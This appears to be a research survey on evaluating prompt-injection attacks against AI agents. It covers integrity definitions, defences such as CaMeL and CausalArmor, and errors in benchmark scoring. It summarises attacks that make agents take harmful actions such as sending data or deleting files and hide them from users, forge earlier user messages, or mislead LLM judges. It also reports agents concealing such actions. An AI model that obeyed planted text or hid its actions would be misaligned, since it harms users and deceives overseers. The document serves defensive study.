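The ratio of tokens used to the normal number, averaged over 15 tasks, ranged from 2.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 36.4 for Kimi K2.6. A few extreme tasks can largely determine this average. For example, it would also be 36.4 if 14 tasks used twice the normal number of tokens and one used 518 times the normal number. An operator would also want to know the total bill and how much the ratio varied between tasks.

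The same study tested four other attacks aimed at specific harmful actions, such as deleting a file that the user wanted to keep. On GPT-5.4, they succeeded in 84.3 per cent of attempts, while the share of task checks that the agent passed changed by only 2.6 percentage points on average. That average does not cover Work Loop, so it does not show that an agent can use 36 times the tokens and still do its job equally well. A test of the user's task can miss both kinds of effect, and they need different checks. A state comparison would find the deleted file, but only a record of token use would reveal the loop.

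### Whether the user finds out

A user who quickly learns of an unwanted payment may be able to stop it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which most attacks therefore had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final response. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and the attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

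A program checked the action, usually by matching the agent's tool calls. A language model then scored the final response from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, including concealment, and each score had to exceed 7. Dziemian and colleagues chose this threshold from experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. They ignored the record of tool calls when judging concealment because they considered such records too long and complex for most users to inspect.

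The competition had 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes. The ASR ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both old models. These rates divide successes by all attempts, but participants submitted only 67,634 attempts for judging, after seeing the agent's response. The overall success rate is 3.2 per cent of attempts or 12.8 per cent of submissions.

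Seven of the 41 scenarios checked only the action, so an attack counted as successful even if the agent told the user everything. Another two used only the language model's judgment of the response. In the remaining 32, an agent that took the harmful action and then admitted it counted as having resisted the attack. This is reasonable for a setting the user can change back, but an admission does little good after the agent has published a password. Reporting both the rate of harmful actions and the share of them that the agent disclosed would cover both cases.

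*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, by Animesh Shaw, measures disclosure separately. After an attack succeeds, a language model assesses whether the agent told the user about it. Only one of 43 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra when the agent had no defence. In that case, the agent sent out the data and reported only that it had completed the user's task. Shaw calls this a directional finding. One case is compatible with almost any rate of concealment, so the measure will be informative only for models that attackers compromise more often.

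## Integrity as a limit on what untrusted text may influence

A trial shows what one attack did to one system, and a different attack may do more. Some researchers therefore define integrity as a limit on what untrusted text may affect, such as which tools an agent calls or who receives an email, rather than by the results of particular attacks. They don't have to guess the attacker's goal, and for some systems they can prove that the limit holds for every possible text. They must still decide which kinds of influence to allow.

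The idea dates from the 1970s. *SPA* (2026), which describes a defence for agents, traces it to Kenneth Biba's rule that low-integrity data should not influence actions that need trustworthy inputs.

### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines "no influence" strictly. It models a system as a machine that several users operate by issuing commands. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

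To check this, take any sequence of commands w and delete the ones that group G issued, which leaves a shorter sequence P(w). If out(u, w) is what user u sees after w, then G does not interfere with group G′ when

out(u, w) = out(u, P(w)) for every sequence w and every user u in G′

Now let G be the outsiders who send emails and G′ the person whose assistant summarizes them. Noninterference requires the assistant's output to be the same whether or not the emails arrived, which is possible only if the assistant ignores them. A summary has to depend on the document and a spam label on the message, so strict noninterference rules out every useful system of this kind.

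Goguen and Meseguer already allowed for exceptions. Their policies can let two groups affect each other only through a named set of commands, or forbid an influence only under certain conditions. Agent designers use similar exceptions.

### Fixed plans, tracked values and permitted flows

One way to relax the requirement is to fix the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email from Bob, the plan is to find the email, summarize it and show the summary. The email can still influence the summary, but it cannot change the list of tool calls, for example by adding a payment.

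Like Tool Filter, a fixed plan fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need. An attacker can also succeed without changing the plan. If the plan is to send a report to the address in the meeting notes, an attacker who changes that address gets the report.

CaMeL, a 2025 defence by Debenedetti and others, therefore also tracks where each value came from. It builds on a design by Willison, described in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), in which one model has tools but never sees untrusted data, and another reads the untrusted data but has no tools. In CaMeL, the first model writes the plan and the second extracts values from the documents. A separate program tags every value with its origin and checks the tags against a policy before each tool call. A policy might allow emails only to addresses the user supplied.

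CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add a tool call to the plan or put a value where the policy forbids it, but it doesn't guarantee that a permitted value is correct. If a seller's hidden text causes the second model to omit a gas leak from a summary, every tag is correct but the summary still misleads the buyer.

Untrusted text can also influence a choice without supplying a value. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models a plan that sends an outsider a 1 or a 0 depending on the second model's answer. Both numbers are constants from the plan, so they pass the check on tags. But an injection can make the answer depend on the user's private notes, so the outsider learns something about them. CaMeL's stricter mode is meant to close this gap by also tagging values with the conditions that led to them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a similar gap in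 FIDES, another defence that labels data.

The remaining way to relax the limit is to list the permitted flows, for instance by naming the people an agent may email. Somebody has to write these rules for each tool. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider this impractical when users install many add-ons from strangers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that cautious rules would stop an agent from following instructions in outside documentation, which it may have good reason to do.

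### A machine-checked definition

Dongol's definition, from November 2026, uses the task itself as the standard, so it doesn't need a separate list for each task. It compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor, a program that allows or denies each tool call. The reference agent differs only in that its model never follows instructions in untrusted text.

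An agent leaks a pair of secrets if an attacker can send it a single text and tell from its messages which of the two secrets it holds. The agent is "relatively secure" if it leaks only pairs that the reference agent also leaks, though perhaps in response to a different text.

Suppose Alice's assistant may send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker emails "send your calendar" without asking for a meeting, and the assistant obeys. The assistant is still relatively secure, because the attacker could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting. If the email makes the assistant send Alice's password-reset code, the assistant is not relatively secure, because no email would make the reference agent send it. A test of targeted success would count both attacks as successful.

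The main theorem concerns a monitor that permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. With such a monitor, every plan is relatively secure, whatever the attacker writes, if each injection triggers a single tool call and the secrets don't affect when the model obeys. The monitor has to act immediately, because an agent that reads the email first and gives up its email tool later can leak secrets in between. Dongol also proved verdicts for 25 small example agents, and the proof checker Isabelle/HOL verified all of these results.

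The definition has several limits:

- It covers only agents with a fixed plan, so it excludes agents that choose each tool call as they go.
- It covers only leaks. An injection that deletes a file or pays a thief is outside its scope unless it also reveals a secret, so the definition is more about confidentiality than integrity.
- A monitor that denies every call passes, and Dongol notes that researchers must check task completion separately.
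- The basic version can accept a large leak. Suppose the reference agent tells an outsider whether one guess at a PIN is right. An injection that reveals the whole PIN then counts as secure, because some guess would distinguish any two PINs. A stricter version rejects this, and the theorem about withdrawing tools holds for that version too.

### Intent-to-execution integrity

Qu and colleagues proposed a broader standard in May 2026. They compare an agent, which turns a user's request into actions, to a compiler, which must preserve a program's meaning when translating it into machine instructions. They set four conditions for an agent to translate requests faithfully when some of the data or tools are hostile.

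| Condition | What it requires | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action results from an authenticated user's instruction | An agent summarizing an email forwards the user's files because the email says to |
| Data flow integrity | Values in tool calls obey rules about where they came from and where they may go | A planted line in a log makes the agent include passwords in a report to a colleague |
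| Judgment integrity | Irrelevant changes to untrusted data do not change the agent's decisions | A paper calls itself the best in its field and gets a better review |
| Tool integrity | Every tool does only what its description states | An image generator secretly copies the user's login key |

Qu and colleagues argue that the four conditions are enough because an agent does only three things: it reasons about data, constructs an action or runs a tool. Judgment integrity protects the reasoning, instruction and data flow integrity protect the action, and tool integrity protects the execution. This is a sensible way to look for gaps, but it isn't a formal proof like Dongol's, because the conditions are partly informal. The conditions also concern only attacks, so an agent that misreads a legitimate invoice may violate none of them.

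They assessed 11 defences and found none that meets all four conditions. They credit CaMeL with fully enforcing instruction and data flow integrity, though Dongol describes its security as argued from the design, not proved. None of the defences guarantees judgment integrity, and six don't address it.

### Judgment integrity and the résumé

Let q be the user's request, d the untrusted data and J(q, d) the agent's decision. If an attacker adds text δ to the data, judgment integrity requires

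J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d) for every task-irrelevant δ

Qu and colleagues call an addition task-irrelevant if it would not change a correct reasoner's answer. The data has to influence the decision, but under this definition only the parts relevant to the question may do so.

This works in the résumé example. The employer asks whether the applicant has three years of PyTorch experience. The applicant has one, and the model answers "no" when given the original résumé.

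| Addition to the résumé | Does it change the correct answer? | Answer that judgment integrity requires |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction to answer "yes" | No | "No" |
| A false claim of five years with PyTorch | Yes, if the résumé is the only evidence | Either answer is allowed |
| "Widely regarded as an exceptional engineer" | No | "No" |

The hidden instruction is the easy case. It contains no evidence about the applicant, so a model that changes its answer has failed.

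The false claim is relevant, so it is allowed to influence the model's answer. A careful person who had only the résumé would now answer "yes", and the model is allowed to do the same, even though the employer gets a wrong answer. If the researcher instead takes the correct answer from the applicant's real career, as in a test of accuracy under attack, the false claim becomes irrelevant, and a model that relies on the claim fails. But no model could reliably pass that test by reading résumés, because an honest résumé and a dishonest one can be identical.

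Flattery is irrelevant to how many years an applicant has used PyTorch. Its relevance is harder to judge if the employer asks which applicant is the most promising. Praise from a named former manager is evidence of ability, while the same words from the applicant are much weaker evidence. A paper's claim that experts regard it as the best in its field would also be relevant if a reader had reason to believe it. Relevance therefore depends on the question and the speaker as well as the words.

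Qu and colleagues anticipate the objection that judgment integrity is too vague to be useful. They concede that it is harder to formalize than the other conditions, but argue that naming it exposes a gap in existing defences. Their argument is convincing for hidden instructions and empty self-praise, which nearly everyone would call irrelevant. In less clear cases, researchers can make the condition testable by fixing the question and having several people label each addition as relevant or irrelevant before the test.

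The formula also needs to be paired with a measure of accuracy, because a model that answers "no" to every résumé never changes its decision and so has perfect judgment integrity, but is useless. A model that rejects a qualified applicant for hiding an instruction in the résumé violates the condition, although some employers would approve of the rejection. Those employers can put this rule in the trusted instruction, which makes the hidden text relevant to the decision.

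### Asking what caused an action

Causal attribution asks whether an agent would have taken an action without a particular piece of text. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, use it to detect attacks. When an agent proposes a risky action Y, such as a payment, their defence removes one part X of the context C and measures how much less likely the action becomes:

Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

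Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize an invoice, and the agent proposes to pay £500 into account 9902. The model gives this action a probability of 0.8. Without the invoice, the probability is 0.001, so Δ for the invoice is about 6.7 (using natural logarithms). Without the user's request, the probability is 0.6, so Δ for the request is about 0.3. The proposed payment therefore depends much more on the invoice than on the user's request.

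The defence flags a piece of untrusted text if its influence exceeds that of the user's request or comes within a chosen margin of it. It divides both influence figures by the length of the proposed action before comparing them. After flagging the text, it removes suspicious instructions from it, hides the agent's later reasoning and lets the agent choose again, so a false alarm need not stop the task.

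On AgentDojo, Kim and colleagues found that the user's request generally had the larger influence when there was no attack. But this need not hold for every task. If a user writes "pay the bill in this file", the account number comes from the file, and the correct payment is almost impossible without it. Text can therefore have a large influence without being hostile.

Removing one piece of text at a time can also miss an attack. If an attacker plants the same instruction in two emails, the agent may still obey it after either email is removed, so each appears to have little influence. Removing both would reveal the effect, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of pieces.

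Kim and colleagues derive an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds:

T × m × exp(−(β + γ))

T is the number of steps and m is the number of harmful actions available. β measures how strongly the model prefers the right action when the untrusted text is absent, and γ measures how much the cleaned text favours the right action over a harmful one. With 10 steps and five harmful actions, the limit is about 0.2 per cent if β + γ is 10. If the sum is 3, the limit is above 100 per cent and therefore uninformative. The derivation also assumes that γ is positive, which amounts to assuming that the cleaning worked.

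The same approach can reveal when an unwanted action has little to do with the attack. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote 4,200 pairs of emails, each pair differing in one clause. One version falsely claimed that the user's assistant had permission to reply, and the other just said that an automated reply would be fine. The user had asked only for a summary, so the assistant should not have replied to either.

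| Model | Replied, false permission | Replied, neutral clause |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.0% | 49.8% |
| SecAlign 70B | 88.2% | 85.1% |

The false claim raised the rate for Llama, an old model, by only about four percentage points. A test with only the first version would suggest that the claim fooled Llama more than half the time. Because the neutral clause also invites a reply, the comparison measures only the effect of claiming permission. An email with no mention of a reply would be a better baseline for measuring the effect of the whole email.

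### When the user delegates authority to the text

A user can also give untrusted text authority, for example by telling an agent to "do what the email asks". *AutoDojo* sorts user tasks into three classes by how much they leave to outside content:

- In a fully specified task, the user gives the action and all its details, as in "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street."
- In a param-open task, the user gives the action but leaves some details to the content, as in "Pay the bill in this file."
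- In an action-open task, the content determines the action itself, as in "Do all the tasks on my to-do list" at a certain web address.

With no defence, AgentDojo's standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, an old model, succeeded in 87.5 per cent of the action-open cases, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 per cent in the other two classes. Filters that look for planted instructions are particularly weak on action-open tasks, because the attacker's text can look like another item on the list and so doesn't need to sound like a command to the model. Adaptive attacks against one such filter, PIGuard, succeeded in 54.2 per cent of action-open cases and 17.3 per cent of fully specified ones.

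Three defences that restrict the agent's actions or the sources of its values kept the attack success rate (ASR) at or below 11 per cent in every class. Two of them, Progent and DRIFT, permitted only tools that read information for many action-open tasks. This blocks the attacker's payment, but presumably also blocks any legitimate item on the list that requires a change.

Delegation makes attacks harder to define as well as to defend against. Under instruction integrity, Qu and colleagues treat actions that come from outside content as authorized if the user has explicitly delegated trust to that content and the actions fall "within the delegated scope". If the user says "do what the email asks" and the email asks for all the user's files, the literal scope includes sending them. Few users would mean that, but the scorer cannot determine the intended limit from the words alone.

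Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how agents handle such limits. In 300 scenarios, a user let an agent carry out certain kinds of request from a colleague, and the colleague then asked for something outside that range. Three models, all since superseded, complied 30 to 36 per cent of the time. After the agent had handled some ordinary requests from the colleague, the rate fell to 7.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 24 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4. The users had not said what was excluded, so whether some of these responses count as failures depends on how the researchers read an unclear instruction.

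Stating the limit made a larger difference in another test. In an email, a colleague requested a permitted internal task and a message to an outsider that the user had not approved. GPT-5.4 sent the outside message in 34 per cent of 100 scenarios, and GPT-5.2 in 65 per cent. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and 12 per cent for GPT-5.2. A written limit also makes the trial easier to score, because the researcher does not have to guess what the user wanted.

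### Whether the problem is permanent

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no agent can block every attack without also refusing some legitimate requests. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, in which a flow of information is acceptable or not depending on its context, including who sends it, who receives it and under what authority. An attacker can lie about any of these. For example, someone who emails a request for a travel refund may add that the department head has approved it. That claim contains no command, so separating instructions from data doesn't help, and ignoring it would be wrong if the approval is real.

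The formal argument has four premises:

1. Some actions are appropriate only if a certain claim is true. The refund is appropriate only if the department head approved it.
2. The agent cannot verify every such claim.
3. For some claim it cannot verify, an attacker can leave the agent with exactly the same information as an honest sender would.
4. The agent's choice depends only on the information it has, apart from chance.

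Suppose the agent pays the refund with probability p when it has this information. It then pays the attacker with probability p and refuses the honest sender with probability 1 − p. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether the second and third premises hold for real systems. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that they do. They expect such cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

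The agent can check such a claim by asking the department head, looking up the approval in a record that outsiders cannot edit, or requiring a digital signature. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that these checks resolve individual cases, but argue that each method covers only some claims and that attackers can keep inventing new ones. However, an agent only needs to verify claims that would justify an action with serious consequences. For example, a company can require approval on record for all refunds, whatever the emails claim.

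The paper's title also claims more than its theorem proves. An agent that refuses whenever it cannot verify a claim would never fall for these attacks, though it would turn away honest people. How serious this trade-off is depends on how often people lie and how much is at stake. Human staff face the same problem, and many businesses accept a little fraud on small refunds and check the large ones.

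The experiments are stronger evidence of current weaknesses than of permanent ones. One model repeatedly rewrote emails to make an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a reply that the user had not authorized. It had up to 45 attempts at each of 150 scenarios and succeeded in 96.7 per cent of them, compared with 0.67 per cent for the original emails. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user. A real assistant might be able to check the user's sent mail for that message, but the one in the test could only send email and was told to send appropriate replies without asking the user.

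The theorem implies that if an agent has the same information in the honest and dishonest versions of a case, a defence that cuts the ASR from 20 to 5 per cent must also raise the refusal rate for honest requests from 80 to 95 per cent. Scoring only the dishonest version would make this look like better security, when the agent has just become less willing to act. Only better information, such as access to the approval record, can reduce both successful attacks and refusals of honest requests.

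## How scoring errors distort attack success rates

Whichever definition of success researchers choose, a scorer (a program, a person or another language model) has to apply it to each trial. All three kinds of scorer make mistakes, which can make one system look safer than another when both are equally vulnerable.

### The criterion and the scorer

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the criterion a researcher has in mind, s, from the judge used in its place, J. Researchers want to draw conclusions about s but cannot consult it directly, so they calculate the attack success rate with J.

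An attack success rate can be misleading because the criterion is poor or because the scorer misapplies a sound one. A researcher could define an undesirable response as one that contains the word "hibiscus", and a program could apply that definition perfectly, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety. Refusal is a poor criterion for a résumé screener for much the same reason.

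A scorer's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Let α be the true share of attacks that succeed. In n trials, αn attacks succeed, and the scorer counts TPR × αn of them on average. The other (1 − α)n fail, and it counts FPR × (1 − α)n of those too. Adding the two and dividing by n gives

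expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The result equals α if the scorer is perfect or if its two kinds of mistake happen to balance.

### Equal accuracy, different results

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against both system A and system B. The scorer is right in 80 per cent of trials on each system, but the expected measured ASR is 46 per cent for A and 60 per cent for B. Only one pair of error rates fits these figures for each system, and the table applies each pair to 100 trials.

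| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | 50 | 50 |
| Successes that the scorer counts | 38 (TPR 76%) | 45 (TPR 90%) |
| Failures that it counts as successes | 8 (FPR 16%) | 15 (FPR 30%) |
| Wrong verdicts | 12 + 8 = 20 | 5 + 15 = 20 |
| Measured ASR | 46% | 60% |

Running more trials would reduce random variation, but the expected gap would still be 14 percentage points, and a significance test would make the gap look more convincing.

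Chouldechova and colleagues cite real cases of uneven scoring errors from jailbreak studies. Two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's style of safe response for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Errors can also differ between attacks. Some jailbreaks add strings of nonsense to the prompt, which may confuse a model into producing text that a judge mistakes for compliance. Prompt injection tests could have a similar problem. If one model tends to quote a planted instruction when it warns the user, a scorer that searches for the attacker's words will count its warnings as successful attacks.

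Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the scorer's error rates separately for each system and attack. They note that jailbreak studies rarely do this.

### When successful attacks are rare

False positives matter most when few attacks succeed. Suppose the true rate is 1 per cent and the scorer has a TPR of 90 per cent and an FPR of 5 per cent. The expected ASR is

0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0585

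or about 5.9 per cent, nearly six times the true rate. In 1,000 trials, ten attacks succeed and the scorer counts nine of them, but it also counts about 50 of the 990 failures. About 85 per cent of the "successes" are therefore mistakes.

The problem does not show in this scorer's accuracy, which is 95 per cent. A scorer that labelled every attack a failure would be 99 per cent accurate, because only 1 per cent of the attacks succeed.

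Such a scorer also makes defences hard to judge. If a defence stopped every attack, the measured ASR would fall only from 5.9 to 5 per cent, so the defence would appear to have prevented about one successful attack in seven.

### Correcting for known errors

A researcher who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978. The error rates come from a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have labelled.

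The correction is unreliable when successes are rare, unless the calibration set is large. Suppose people label 100 failed attacks and find that the scorer counted five of them as successes. The true FPR could plausibly be anything from 2 to 11 per cent. With an FPR of 5 per cent, the formula gives the correct success rate of 1 per cent, but with 2 per cent it gives 4.4 per cent, and with 11 per cent it gives a negative number.

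Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against estimating the error rates once and using them for every model. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so calibration errors have a large effect when that difference is small. When a model judged answers to biology exam questions, the difference was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same calibration for two models ranked the worse one first with high confidence.

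Fiedler suggests checking whether TPR − FPR is the same for both models, but notes that this is not enough to justify using the same error rates for both. TPR − FPR is 0.6 for both system A and system B, but correcting A's result with B's error rates gives (0.46 − 0.30)/0.6, or 27 per cent, when the true rate is 50 per cent. Researchers need to compare the models' TPRs and FPRs separately.

### Shaw's audit of one benchmark

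The formula assumes that each trial actually tested an attack. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (September 2026), Shaw audited a benchmark for indirect prompt injection and the software that ran it, and found four defects.

In one suite of 43 attacks, 39 never reached the agent, but the testing software still counted each as a trial. The software inserted the attacker's text only if a field describing the text's location matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise, it inserted nothing and gave no warning. In those 39 trials, the agent saw whatever text the shared test environment contained by default, so the suite mostly repeated a single attack.

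The software counted an attack as successful if the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, regardless of the arguments it passed. Suppose a user asks an agent to check that certain suppliers are in a database, and a planted comment tells the agent to look up the suppliers' bank details and email them to a stranger. Both tasks need the database tool, so the software would count the attack as successful even if the agent ignored the comment and did only what the user asked.

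Shaw rescored 258 recorded attack runs under two rules. The looser rule counted a run as a success if the model used the tool the attacker wanted, which gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 21.7 per cent (56 runs). The stricter rule also required the arguments to match the attacker's goal, which gave 1.2 per cent (3 runs). The looser rule therefore wrongly counted 53 of the 255 failed attacks as successes, a false positive rate of 21 per cent. It missed no real successes, because an attack with the right arguments also uses the right tool. The runs pool two models and several defences, so 1.2 per cent is not the ASR of any one system.

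The benchmark also reported how often a defence blocked legitimate work. Many tasks needed files that did not exist in the shared environment, and when these tasks failed, the software counted them as blocked by the defence. The clearest sign of this error was a high rate of wrongly blocked tasks even when there was no defence. In 282 recorded runs of harmless tasks, removing failures of this kind cut the rate from 10.3 to 6.7 per cent.

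Models that cannot use tools cause similar confusion. An earlier report concluded that Gemma 4 12B could not use tools, but the model completed all ten of Shaw's simple tool tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B completed none, so Shaw calls its security unmeasurable.

The software kept only overall percentages, so nobody could look up what an agent had done in a particular run. Even the significance tests used counts reconstructed from rounded percentages. Full records also let researchers check the benchmark itself later. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes giving two models the transcripts of failed runs, along with the written policy and the answer key, and asking them whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault.

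Shaw's replacement software gives every scenario its own files, emails and database. Each attack has an exact location, and the run stops if that location does not exist. The software scores success by the tool's arguments as well as its name. Before any run starts, it rejects scenarios that could not measure anything, such as one that puts the attack in a file that the user's task never opens. It saves a full record of each run.

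These fixes address all four defects, but the new utility score, which measures success on the user's task, still checks only which tools the agent used. An agent that emails the right report to the wrong person would pass. Shaw corrected this flaw only in the attack score.

In the audit's most striking result, the original benchmark gave Llama 3.1 8B, an old model, an ASR of 62.8 per cent and the corrected one gave it zero, although the model reached the planted text in 41 of the 43 attacks. Unlike the fall from 21.7 to 1.2 per cent, this drop does not come from rescoring the same runs. The attacks changed as well as the scoring, from mostly one crude instruction to 43 subtler ones, and Llama may really have obeyed the crude one. Shaw warns that the zero does not show that the model is safe.

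The audit covers one benchmark with five tools, and the attacks did not adapt to the defences, so it shows how large these errors can be but not how common they are. Undelivered attacks also affect at least one other recent result. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an ASR of zero for CaMeL on tasks from AppWorld, but notes that CaMeL's results partly reflect problems in delivering the attacks.

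Researchers can check that injected text reaches the agent before they test whether the agent resists an attack. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) first ran each user task with a harmless marker in place of the attack and confirmed that the marker appeared in what the agent read.

### Broken tasks and forced tools

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found two faults in AgentDojo that make agents look less useful under attack than they are. One is that in some tasks, the attacker's text overwrites information the agent needs. For example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attack replaces the amount and the account number. The agent cannot pay the bill even if it ignores the attack, and a defence that removes the attacker's text cannot restore the details. Someone who could erase a bill could cause this failure without a language model, so the failed task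 is no evidence about the agent.

The second fault is that some checks fail a run for one extra message. In one task, the agent has to send Alice a summary of an article, and her inbox must then contain exactly one more message than before.

When Bhagwatkar and colleagues repaired both kinds of fault, GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 60.9 to 72.2 per cent. Some of this rise may come from a change of definition. If a run includes an extra message that is the attacker's, it should fail under AgentDojo's strict definition, but a check that ignores extra messages passes it.

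They found a larger distortion in Agent Security Bench, where an agent divides a task into two steps and selects tools for each. An attack succeeds if the agent calls one of the attacker's tools, but the benchmark added those tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them. When the agent could choose freely from the full set, which still included the attacker's tools, GPT-4o's attack success rate fell from about 74 to 9 per cent.

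The detailed results suggest a slightly smaller fall. The original ASR is 67.5 per cent there without a defence, and 73.6 per cent with a defence that puts markers around untrusted text. Even so, the forced tools explain most of GPT-4o's original ASR. They explain much less for Llama 3.3 70B, another old model, whose ASR fell only from 62.6 to 52.9 per cent.

The difference may arise because Llama tended to call every available tool, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues observed. This earned it a perfect utility score because the benchmark checked only whether the agent had called the required tools. Such a model will also call the attacker's tools with or without an injection, so the 52.9 per cent should be compared with the rate when there is no injection.

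### Exact programs

All these faulty checks were exact programs. A program gives the same verdict every time and does not follow instructions in planted text, but it also repeats any mistake in its rule. The risk is greatest when a task has several acceptable outcomes and the program accepts only one.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The agents were operating websites and desktop software, with no attacker involved. The score was wrong in 15.3 per cent of the runs. In 10.7 per cent, the agent had completed the task but the benchmark's scoring program had rejected the result. In the other 4.7 per cent, the task was impossible. For example, one task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery.

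The type of check seems to matter. On WebArena, where programs compare the text of answers as well as the state of web pages, 5 of 23 runs marked as failures were successes. On WorkArena, where programs check particular database records, none of the 24 runs marked as failures was a success. With a sample this small, WorkArena's true error rate could be above 10 per cent. The audit also covered only failures, so it could not find runs that a program had wrongly passed.

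Wrong passes can be common too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38 per cent of the airline tasks in τ-bench and 6 per cent of the retail tasks, because some tasks should leave the database unchanged. An agent that a defence has shut down can therefore still pass some tasks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested an injection detector that cut their agent's benign utility to about 7 per cent. If they used the retail tasks, that is barely higher than the score of an agent that does nothing.

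*MetaPI* applies the corresponding check to attacks and discards any whose goal is already met when no attack is present.

### Language models as scorers

A program works well for checking whether an attack succeeded if the attacker wants £500 paid into a certain account. It works less well if the attacker wants the agent to reveal a secret in an email, because the agent may paraphrase the secret. *MetaPI* therefore uses a program where it can and a language model where the verdict depends on meaning.

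Zhang and colleagues limit the model's role further. A program first extracts the relevant text, such as the body of an email to one recipient, and the model answers a yes-or-no question about that text alone. It answers three times, and the majority answer is used. On 89 runs, people agreed with 173 of the 178 automatic verdicts on the user's task and the attack.

This agreement is good, but the figure combines two kinds of verdict and does not give the scorer's TPR or FPR. Without a defence, the five models in the study, all since superseded, had ASRs of 11 to 23 per cent, so an FPR of 1 per cent would make little difference. With CaMeL, the ASRs were only 1.0 to 1.7 per cent, and the same FPR could account for most of the successes.

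*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) checked equal numbers of runs that its judges had scored as successes and failures. Agreement was 94 per cent for the judge that helped build the dataset and 98 per cent for the one used in the final evaluation. In every disagreement, the judge had counted a failed attack as a success. Since half of each sample had been scored as successes, about 12 per cent of the first judge's successes and 4 per cent of the second's were wrong. If the 4 per cent figure holds generally, a measured ASR of 50 per cent should be about 48.

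A scorer can also agree closely with human annotators on a sample and still miss some kinds of successful attack. One scorer in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) counts a leak when the response's similarity to the developer's confidential instructions is at least 0.85. It agreed closely with a human annotator on 100 samples (Cohen's kappa of 0.94). But it would probably miss a response that revealed only a single password from long instructions, and the kappa would not reflect this unless the 100 samples included such a case.

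### Attacks that mislead the scorer

A model that reads a hostile document to score a run may obey it, a concern Debenedetti and colleagues had when they chose programs to score AgentDojo runs. Such attacks can succeed, at least when attackers write text to target the judge. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of these attacks, reports that one study found average success rates of 50 to 68 per cent against open models and 27 to 44 per cent against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. All of these models are now old. The survey also cites a benchmark in which changing only the prompt template changed robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

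In most tests of prompt injection, the planted text targets the agent, not the scorer, so these rates probably overstate the risk. But text that persuades an agent that an action is authorized may also persuade a judge, which would then miss the most persuasive attacks most often. Suppose one attack succeeds 80 per cent of the time but the judge misses half of its successes, while a cruder attack succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the judge misses 5 per cent of its successes. With no false positives, the measured rates are 40 and 47.5 per cent, so the less effective attack appears more effective.

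Showing the judge only the extracted text reduces this risk, because the judge no longer reads the document that misled the agent. The risk remains if the agent copies the attacker's words into its own email, which the judge then reads. This could happen in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, where the harm lies in the agent's own writing in 38 of 90 cases. Asking the same model three times gives little protection, since a text that misleads it once will probably mislead it again.

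### What people should check

Human scorers can follow an unusual run and are unlikely to obey a command planted in it, but they are slow and disagree when the criterion is unclear. Two annotators reviewed 111 draft cases for Zhang and colleagues. They agreed 98.2 per cent of the time on whether accepting the attacker's text would cause the specified harm, but 84.7 per cent of the time on whether the user's request settled the disputed decision against the attacker.

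It is usually most efficient to have people check an automatic scorer's results. In the rare-event example, the scorer counts about 59 successes in 1,000 trials. One person could read all 59 and remove the false positives, leaving the nine real successes.

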